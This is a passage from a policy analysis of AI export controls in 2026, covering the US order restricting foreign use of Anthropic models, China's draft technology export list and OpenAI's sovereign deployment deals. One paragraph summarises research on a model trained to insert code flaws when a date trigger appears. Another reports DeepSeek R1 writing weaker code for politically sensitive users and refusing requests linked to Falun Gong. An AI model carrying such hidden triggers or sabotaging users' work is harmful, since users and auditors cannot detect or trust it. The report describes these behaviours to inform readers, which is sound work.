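The finding about military intelligence may be the hardest part of the order to defend. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation covers specific countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The department might argue that a Chinese agent can easily pose as a Kenyan designer, but that reasoning would let it extend any control on a few countries to the whole world.

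The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that Section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler answered that "is-informed" letters do not need interagency approval. That answer addresses the export regulation but leaves open whether the department complied with the statute.

Of the three, Rozenshtein was the most favourable to the government. He called its legal framework plausible and thought that a complete ban on foreign access might be justified if Anthropic's filters did not work. He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, which relied on a provision about military intelligence and did not mention particular outputs. The Harvard essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The department could probably require a licence for the weights, but it probably exceeded its powers when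 it barred foreigners from ordinary use. A court might still have upheld the order, since judges often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over the supply-chain designation.

### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's measures. One of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, had built its product on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada who could no longer use the model. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

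MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which another statute protects from some trade controls. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, so it is still undecided whether the government can treat the use of a hosted model as an export.

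HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get companies better results than litigation. Cooperation was faster for Anthropic. The Pentagon case had lasted more than six months when the appeals court ruled against the company, whereas Anthropic had Fable 5 back in under three weeks. But this comparison omits the value a judgment would have had for everyone else. Although Anthropic got its models back, the government kept a power that it can use against any other company.

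### What Anthropic agreed to

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed the partial release of Mythos 5 in a letter of 26 June. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. Four days later he withdrew the June controls on both models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

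The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised by DW. Anthropic published its own list of commitments on 30 June. It will give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to help with testing, promptly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. Finally, it will provide people and computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

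None of these commitments is to foreign users. Anthropic did not promise to give them notice of a future cutoff or to challenge another order based on nationality. Microsoft's pledge to European governments, by contrast, includes going to court.

Early testing could help foreigners indirectly, because the government is less likely to abruptly recall a model it has already examined. But the government had examined Fable 5 too. Testing could also delay a model's release abroad.

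A scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, may be more useful. It would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill an attacker needs and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would make it more embarrassing for officials to ban a model worldwide over a minor flaw, though it would not stop them.

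The new arrangements also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a practice it admits is unpopular with customers. It has now promised to tell the US government about patterns of misuse, but has not said whether these reports may identify users. Foreign users have less protection than Americans against what US agencies do with such information.

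### Foreign Mythos partners

It is less clear when the foreign organisations in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 back. The partial release of 26 June was for American institutions only. From 30 June a licence was no longer required, but on that day Anthropic was still working with the government on extending access to its domestic and international partners. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored but gave no separate date for partners abroad.

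If Anthropic could lawfully serve these partners and still waited for the government's agreement, officials were influencing who got the model without a formal order. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the US government had earlier been concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

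### GPT-5.6 and the next releases

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. It had shown officials the model beforehand and limited the release at their request. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability within weeks. It also said such government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

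The government apparently needed no export order to get this result. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight, and Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit when he told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June executive order. Under the executive order, no licence is mandatory, but a company that declines to take part risks a letter that imposes one. Taking part does not guarantee that a company will avoid such a letter, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch.

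A staggered release is less harsh on foreigners than a shutdown because they lose nothing they already have. However, they may have to wait longer than Americans for a new model, and they can't easily find out why. The approved list for GPT-5.6 consisted of organisations, and its known terms did not mention citizenship.

No second order barring people from a model by nationality appears to have become public, but one could exist, because is-informed letters are confidential. A company would struggle to hide the withdrawal of a popular model. However, the government could keep a new model from foreign customers without the public ever learning that a letter was the reason.

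### How allied governments reacted

Allied governments had no part in the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Semafor reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries expressed frustration at depending on decisions made in Washington. Several governments have since put more effort into AI services they control.

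European governments could do little in the short term, because an order like the one France gave Dresser France in 1982 would not have enabled an Anthropic office in Europe to run Fable 5 on its own.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued its first general rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. The US already restricted the sale of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could lawfully rent them in data centres elsewhere, for example in Malaysia. The rule took effect on 19 November.

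The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. A data centre that starts serving such companies after buying its chips also needs a licence. Companies that use the chips only to recommend products or videos are exempt.

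The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for a small business but not for a laboratory training a leading model. The count includes linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

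The rule restricts access by company ownership, whereas the June order restricted it by individual citizenship. The rule covers the Singapore subsidiary of a company based in Hangzhou, but not a Chinese citizen working for a Singaporean bank. Anthropic used almost the same criterion in its own 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers. A data centre can check who owns a corporate customer much more easily than Anthropic could check every user's citizenship, so it is more practical to obey the rule without blocking customers it doesn't cover.

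BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which are physical goods that export law has always covered, and regulated what their owner may do with them. It did not use the rule to declare that remote use is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The rule also formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on the weights of advanced AI models, which nobody had enforced.

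This weakens the legal theory behind the June order. If BIS already had the power to control any foreigner's use of American technology over the internet, it would not have needed to regulate that use through the chips. This also means that no published rule specifies when the government may cut off a foreign user's access to a hosted model. The chip rule has a numerical threshold, gives data centres that already serve such companies 90 days to obtain a licence and invites public comments until January 2027. The letter to Anthropic had no threshold, and the company had to obey it the same evening.

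Congress could still give the government the missing power to regulate foreigners' remote use of any technology it already controls. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the remote access bill had passed the House but not the Senate by mid-November. If the bill became law, the government would only need to put a model on the control list, or send another letter, to have a much stronger case than it had in June.

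The chip rule may also make some foreign users more dependent on American companies. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they do. A Brazilian company that wants to run a downloadable model on its own chips, so that no foreign provider can switch it off, must now wait for an American licence to get the chips. It can avoid the wait by renting chips in Brazil from an American cloud company, but the US government could also send that company a letter ordering it to restrict foreigners' access.

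## Chinese AI developers between Beijing and foreign users

A Brazilian company that wants a model no American official can switch off will probably choose a Chinese one, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest models that anyone can download. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), says the worldwide adoption of these models might change which countries others rely on for technology. The best-known developers are DeepSeek in Hangzhou, the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot in Beijing, which makes Kimi. The Chinese government can demand their users' data, control what they export and block foreigners from buying the companies.

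### What Chinese law lets the state demand

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies can ask for this help directly. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for an investigation. The agencies must follow strict approval procedures, but these are internal and don't require an independent judge to sign the request.

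Chinese AI developers' duties to their government do not depend on the user's nationality. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores data in China, where officials can reach it most easily. Alibaba sells access to Qwen from data centres in China and abroad, including in Singapore, and Moonshot offers its foreign service through a Singapore company. Foreign servers help protect users' data if the staff who control the servers are also abroad. If engineers in Beijing can still open the files, the Chinese state can pressure those engineers, much as American authorities can use a warrant to obtain data that Microsoft controls in Dublin.

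Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 requires. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the law did not oblige Huawei to build back doors into its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the security agencies in court. Clarke has the better argument. The US government can also issue secret demands, but Yahoo could contest one before a judge, and American companies publish at least rough ranges for the number they receive.

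Much less is known about how often China uses these powers on AI companies. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence. That November the Financial Times described a White House memo accusing Alibaba of giving the Chinese military access to customer data. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it. TikTok, whose Chinese owner ByteDance is subject to the same laws, has said it never received a Chinese request for European users' data. No leak comparable to Snowden's has come out of China, so the accusations and denials are both weak evidence. Foreign users have to judge the risk from the law and from what data is stored where.

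Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without Beijing's approval. If a French court ordered DeepSeek to hand over a chat stored there, the company would face a conflict between the order and Chinese law, similar to OVHcloud's. But DeepSeek would have few assets in France for the court to seize, unlike OVHcloud in Canada.

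### Bans and privacy orders against DeepSeek

Italy acted first, within days of DeepSeek's sudden rise in popularity in January 2025. Its data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but this did not delete the user data DeepSeek held.

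DeepSeek conceded more to South Korea. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025, after the privacy regulator raised concerns. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without consent, including the text of their prompts, which it sent to a Chinese cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts in April, revised its privacy policy and returned to the Korean app stores later that month. The changes were minor for DeepSeek and restored its access to a valuable market.

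In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, declared DeepSeek's transfers of German users' data to China unlawful because DeepSeek had not shown that the data would have protection equivalent to that in the EU. Kamp could not easily enforce an order against a company in Hangzhou, so she reported the app as illegal content to two American companies, Apple and Google, and left them to decide whether to remove it from their app stores.

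Other governments have mainly protected their own systems. Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic barred DeepSeek from government systems in 2025. US federal agencies and several states banned the app on official devices, according to AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, which cites Computer Weekly. These bans still allow private users to send their data to China. They usually cover the app or the hosted service, which is sensible because a copy of the model running on a ministry's own computers sends no data to DeepSeek.

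### Chinese content rules in models used abroad

China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under an accompanying standard, developers should test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and confirm that it refuses at least 95 percent of them. The rules exempt services that are not available to the public in China, so a developer could lawfully train a second, less restricted model for foreigners, but that would cost money and might attract unwelcome attention. Developers that release the domestic model everywhere over-comply, because they apply restrictions to users abroad that Chinese law does not require.

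In a study published in early 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 political questions to four Chinese and five American models, repeating each question 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models were still more restrictive than the American ones when the questions were in English. The models tested are now old. Omissions in an answer are harder for users to notice than refusals.

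Some of this censorship happens in the app, where a filter can delete an answer while the user is reading it. A downloaded model has no such filter, but its training can still make it censor answers. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but not all its findings have been unfavourable. Its later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. The censorship that foreign users notice therefore varies by model and language.

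The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 model without DeepSeek's app, giving it 50 programming tasks in 121 variants, some of which mentioned politically sensitive groups or places. It ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 runs. R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the prompt contained nothing sensitive, and in about 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning the code in its reasoning. The weaker code would give a Tibetan organisation reason to avoid the model, whether or not DeepSeek intended it. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had, and guessed that political training had spoiled the model's behaviour in related situations, which is plausible but unproven.

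### What a downloaded model protects against

Once a hospital in São Paulo has a DeepSeek model's weights and the software to run them on its own computers, nobody in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, can switch the model off. Patients' questions stay on the hospital's machines. The hospital can check this by disconnecting the computers from the internet and seeing that the model still works. If the hospital rents computers instead, the data is exposed to the cloud company and its home government, but still not to DeepSeek.

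Users can also change a downloaded model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. Users of a hosted model cannot retrain it this way. Most users of downloaded models will not do so either, because retraining takes skill and expensive chips.

The remaining dangers come from the downloaded files and from what the user connects to the model. Some downloads include program code that runs when the user loads the model, so a careful user takes only the weights and runs them with software from another source. Weights alone can't send data anywhere, but an AI agent with access to e-mail could if someone had trained it to. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert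 flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and that ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate back door of this kind in a leading Chinese model, but testing could easily miss one because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

Users also depend on the developer for the next version. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The Foundation thinks Beijing supports open weights partly as a hedge against American restrictions on chips. That gives China a strategic interest in continuing, but this could change. Also in July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and another developer, Z.ai. TechRepublic's *China Considers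 Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says people in the industry reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in one July speech, and argues that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

### Announcement No. 48 and the draft export list

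On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Science and Technology Ministry issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposed additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies and invited comments until 15 November. It also required companies to register exports of the proposed technologies immediately, before the additions are final.

The registration duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The Commerce Ministry can also require registration in other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The company must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The announcement does not require the company to obtain approval or to wait after registering.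 The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

The existing catalogue has two parts, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET: technologies that nobody may export, and a longer list that companies may export subject to restrictions. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary on the financial site 华尔街见闻 by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gives three of the draft's numerical thresholds for AI as examples: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the trained numbers in a model), and performance among the top ten in the world. It does not explain how they combine. The Biden administration's abandoned control on model weights also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it too exempted published weights.

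The draft's treatment of online access matters most to foreign users. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who only sends questions to a model does not receive the technology. The June order against Anthropic rested on the opposite theory. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model.

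| How the developer supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app, API or online software | Not an export of the model |
| Small version running on a user's device | Not an export of the model |
| Copy installed on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Open publication of the weights | Automatic licence available |
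| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

With an automatic licence, the developer can in effect export as soon as it files the paperwork. The exemption for online access lets Chinese companies keep selling to foreign users, but it leaves those users' data exposed. It also doesn't guarantee them service, because Beijing can still tell a company to stop serving them without calling the service an export.

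### Releasing a top-ranked model openly

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to publish the weights of a model that has 2.5 trillion parameters and was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Internal tests suggest that the model would rank fifth in the world. It meets all three thresholds, so the way the ministries combine them does not affect this case.

For now the developer only has to register. The spokesperson said that exporters must judge for themselves whether they are covered, and this one clearly is. The form suits a sale better than an open release, which is free and available to everyone. But according to the CCTV-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, both registered within a week of the announcement and then published models and licensed them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's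 assurance that companies can continue commercialising "as usual". Two smooth registrations under a new rule, reported by state media, don't show that officials would never object. Registration gives officials advance notice of a release, so they could still stop it with a telephone call.

If the draft became final unchanged, the developer would first have to make sure that no ban applied. The draft forbids the export of models of any size trained on China's "core data", a legal category for data vital to national security or the economy. It restricts models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

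The draft also bans exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but only restricts AI-assisted searches for software flaws. A model that ranks fifth in the world can probably do both once someone removes its safeguards, and anyone with the weights can try to remove them. The release can go ahead if the ban covers only tools built to write malicious code. A ban on every model with that ability would stop the open models that foreign users most want. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the ministry promised easy licences for open publication and the broader reading would make that promise almost useless for the best models. But the ministry could adopt the broader reading after a serious cyberattack.

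If a model is only restricted, the draft makes it easier for the developer to publish the weights than to sell a private copy abroad. The developer could get an automatic licence to upload the weights. Once published, the technology would be outside the controls, and a company in Brazil could copy it without Beijing's permission. To install a private copy at a bank in Frankfurt before publication, the developer would need an ordinary licence.

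A developer can't know before release whether its model will rank in the top ten, because the model has no public ranking yet. Nor can it know how long the model will stay there. The ministry says it will remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but a few months is a long delay for an AI model.

The consultation closed on 15 November. As of early December, the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so companies still have to register and the proposed bans and licences are not yet in force. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told the CCTV-linked account that companies now want clearer instructions on how to apply the rules.

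### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

A company can try to escape its home government's control by moving abroad before it becomes important. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect attracted worldwide attention in March 2025 with Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and programming. The company's foreign links soon caused trouble. The US Treasury asked whether an investment by the American venture capital firm Benchmark broke US rules on investing in Chinese AI. Manus also relied partly on Claude, which Anthropic did not offer in China. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore and dismissed most of its staff in China.

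Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, formally a Singaporean company, for a reported price of more than $2 billion. In January China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology transfer and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that Beijing had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China. Meta maintained that the purchase was legal.

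On 27 April 2026, China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Undoing the purchase was harder than stopping it beforehand would have been, because Manus employees had reportedly already moved into Meta's Singapore office. No later decision appears to have reversed the order.

Beijing had a hold over Manus regardless of where the company was registered, because its founders were Chinese citizens and it had first developed its technology in China. Chinese regulators reviewing exports also increasingly look beyond a deal's formal structure and changes of ownership, according to *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026). Under the October announcement, a company that comes under foreign control must register before any listed technology is transferred. That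 requirement would probably bring a start-up like Manus to the ministry's attention before it left China, if its technology were on the list.

Besides reviewing deals, Beijing can keep a company's staff from leaving the country. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by AI Tool Briefing, the government now controls travel by DeepSeek's researchers. As the Manus case shows, foreign customers can infer little from a Singapore address about which government can give orders to a Chinese-founded company.

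### The American accusation of distillation

Chinese developers face pressure from the United States, a host state where they have users and get some of their technology. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation. In February, Anthropic had alleged more specifically that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests it attributed to DeepSeek asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If the attribution is right, DeepSeek used an American model to help it meet Chinese content rules.

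China had already given its main reply in talks in July, when its officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Laboratories everywhere do use it, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and opening accounts under false names to get around a ban is harder to defend. The same Reuters report quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

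The US government has few direct ways to punish these companies. They have little property in the United States, and the government can't recall weights they have already published. It can restrict their access to chips and press American companies to close their accounts. It could also blacklist them, although China's blocking rules might then forbid others in China to comply. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists chip controls and the crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors. If that happened, the Brazilian company could keep the model it had downloaded, but its next free upgrade would be further behind the American models its competitors could rent.

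## Selling national AI from an American company

Some governments do not want a Chinese model but fear that Washington could cut off an American one. American companies offer them a compromise called a sovereign deployment, which is an AI or cloud service over which the host state, or a company under its law, holds some control. OpenAI sells the best-known version. The degree of control can vary, as its deals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Germany show.

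### What OpenAI for Countries offers

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries as part of Stargate, its data centre venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up national funds for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project and thus "in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI planned to work closely with the US government, which controls exports, to decide where its technology could go.

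OpenAI wrote in a short security paper that nobody gets access to its models without its direct approval, and that it assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it because some models may be unsuitable for some locations. One of the paper's three guiding principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A partner country therefore can't count on getting OpenAI's best model when American customers do, even if it has paid for the data centre. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of its contracts with governments, so outsiders can't tell what notice or compensation a partner would get if it lost the service.

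The stated purpose of OpenAI for Countries is to spread "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Its first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The UAE might otherwise have bought from China, as OpenAI can argue, but that argument is about competing with China, and it would justify selling to almost any government.

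### Stargate UAE

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to the UAE because of the country's close ties to China, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). In a deal that came out of President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

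The state-backed company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The plan was for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first 200 megawatts will cost $7.6 billion and provide as much computing power as 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

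Those first 200 megawatts were nearly ready in early December 2026, a few months after the target Kamel (2025) had reported a year earlier in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the two buildings were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they were only then entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation.

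The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Six people told Reuters the UAE was revising the project. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus, and officials were considering putting some facilities underground. G42 said work was going as planned.

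OpenAI has meanwhile signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds from the region also reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A government that supplies both data centres and capital can pressure OpenAI in ways that an ordinary customer can't.

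### OpenAI for Germany

The German deal is far smaller and serves only the public sector and research institutions. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced that civil servants would get OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's Azure software in Germany (OpenAI, 2025). SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips. Even if these were Nvidia's GB300s, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would provide only about 4 percent of the computing power of Stargate UAE's first two buildings.

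OpenAI and SAP planned to launch the service in 2026, but neither appears to have announced by early December that the service had opened. Delos does have two working operations centres and pilot projects with public bodies, including a theatre in Stuttgart, according to BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks*. Delos charges 15 percent more than Microsoft's German list price.

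In November 2025 Delos and Microsoft also made an agreement under which SAP promised to keep Microsoft's services running for Delos's government customers in emergencies, including government sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025). ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP* reported that Microsoft gives Delos the necessary legal rights and access to its cloud source code. This goes further than Microsoft's pledge to contest a shutdown in court, because a German company could keep the services running during the case.

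### Five questions for each deal

Five questions reveal more about these arrangements than the word "sovereign". Some of the answers below are inferences, because the contracts are secret.

| Question | Stargate UAE | OpenAI for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the servers? | G42 owns the buildings and probably the chips | Delos |
| Who holds the weights? | OpenAI | OpenAI controls access, but a copy probably has to run on Delos's servers |
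| Who can read the data? | OpenAI and Oracle as operators, and perhaps G42 | Delos, and OpenAI if it receives prompts or logs |
| Who can stop the service or its updates? | OpenAI, Oracle, G42 and both governments | Delos can stop the service; OpenAI and Microsoft can stop updates, and OpenAI perhaps the model |
| Whose law binds each party? | US law binds OpenAI and Oracle; Emirati law binds G42, and US licence terms cover its chips | German and EU law bind Delos and SAP; US law binds OpenAI and Microsoft |

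Both countries have more control over the data centers than over the models. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that developers encrypt model weights so that only approved chips could unlock them. It also lists hardware-backed security and cryptographic safeguards among the protections for its models abroad. If OpenAI controls the keys, Germany might gain little by seizing Delos's servers, because it couldn't decrypt the weights.

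Sending a copy of the weights to Germany would let the model run there, but it would also give the US government a stronger legal case for requiring a licence. It would transfer the technology itself, which export law covers much more clearly than the ordinary use that the June order restricted.

### Which demands the deals block

The German deal gives the most protection against American requests for data. The CLOUD Act covers data that a provider controls. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* raised the Act as a problem because the service runs on Azure, but Delos runs its own installation of Azure. The consulting firm adesso, which works with Delos, says the installation is physically separate from Microsoft and public authorities control its updates. If so, Microsoft would have nothing to hand over. SAP could still receive a warrant through its American business,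 and OpenAI could receive one for any prompts it gets. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2406260133*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, accused the council that coordinates public IT of describing Delos as more sovereign than it is.

Stargate UAE offers little protection of this kind, because US authorities can order OpenAI and Oracle to produce data and Emirati authorities can pressure G42. OpenAI said in 2025 that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, so a question from Mumbai might pass through a building that the UAE's security adviser ultimately controls.

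Neither arrangement prevents the U.S. government from ordering a company to refuse service. Suppose a tax office in Stuttgart uses an OpenAI model through Delos, and the Commerce Department sends OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Keeping the office's files in Germany would not keep the model working. OpenAI would have to stop sending new versions and might have to withdraw the keys to the old one. The crisis agreement, as SAP and Microsoft describe it, covers Microsoft's cloud services but not OpenAI's models, so Delos might keep the office's e-mail running but lose the chatbot.

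SAP might not even keep the e-mail running. It earns about a third of its revenue in the United States, so an American threat over Microsoft's software would force much the same choice that Deutsche Telekom faced over Bank Melli. A direct order from the German government to continue the service would help SAP, as similar orders helped companies in 1982.

Offering a local version of ChatGPT may make governments more likely to demand changes to it. OpenAI promises to adapt the service to each country's language and culture, and in February 2026 it published principles for doing so. A government that has paid for the data centre can press OpenAI to treat criticism of its rulers as a cultural matter. OpenAI controls the model and could refuse, but it would be refusing a business partner and perhaps an investor.

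Demands for security work are also hard to exclude. No published term of either deal stops OpenAI from working for the Pentagon. Emirati officials are considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, in facilities inside mountains. Nothing OpenAI has published about the programme clearly rules out Emirati forces using its models, though the storage plan does not mean that they will.

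### Washington as seller and gatekeeper

The US government wants foreigners to adopt American AI. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models, security measures and applications for sale abroad. The government can offer loans and diplomatic support for the packages it selects, but the companies must still obey export controls. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* describes the goal as getting allies to adopt American rules for AI as well as American technology, and warns that the EU would then have less room to set its own standards.

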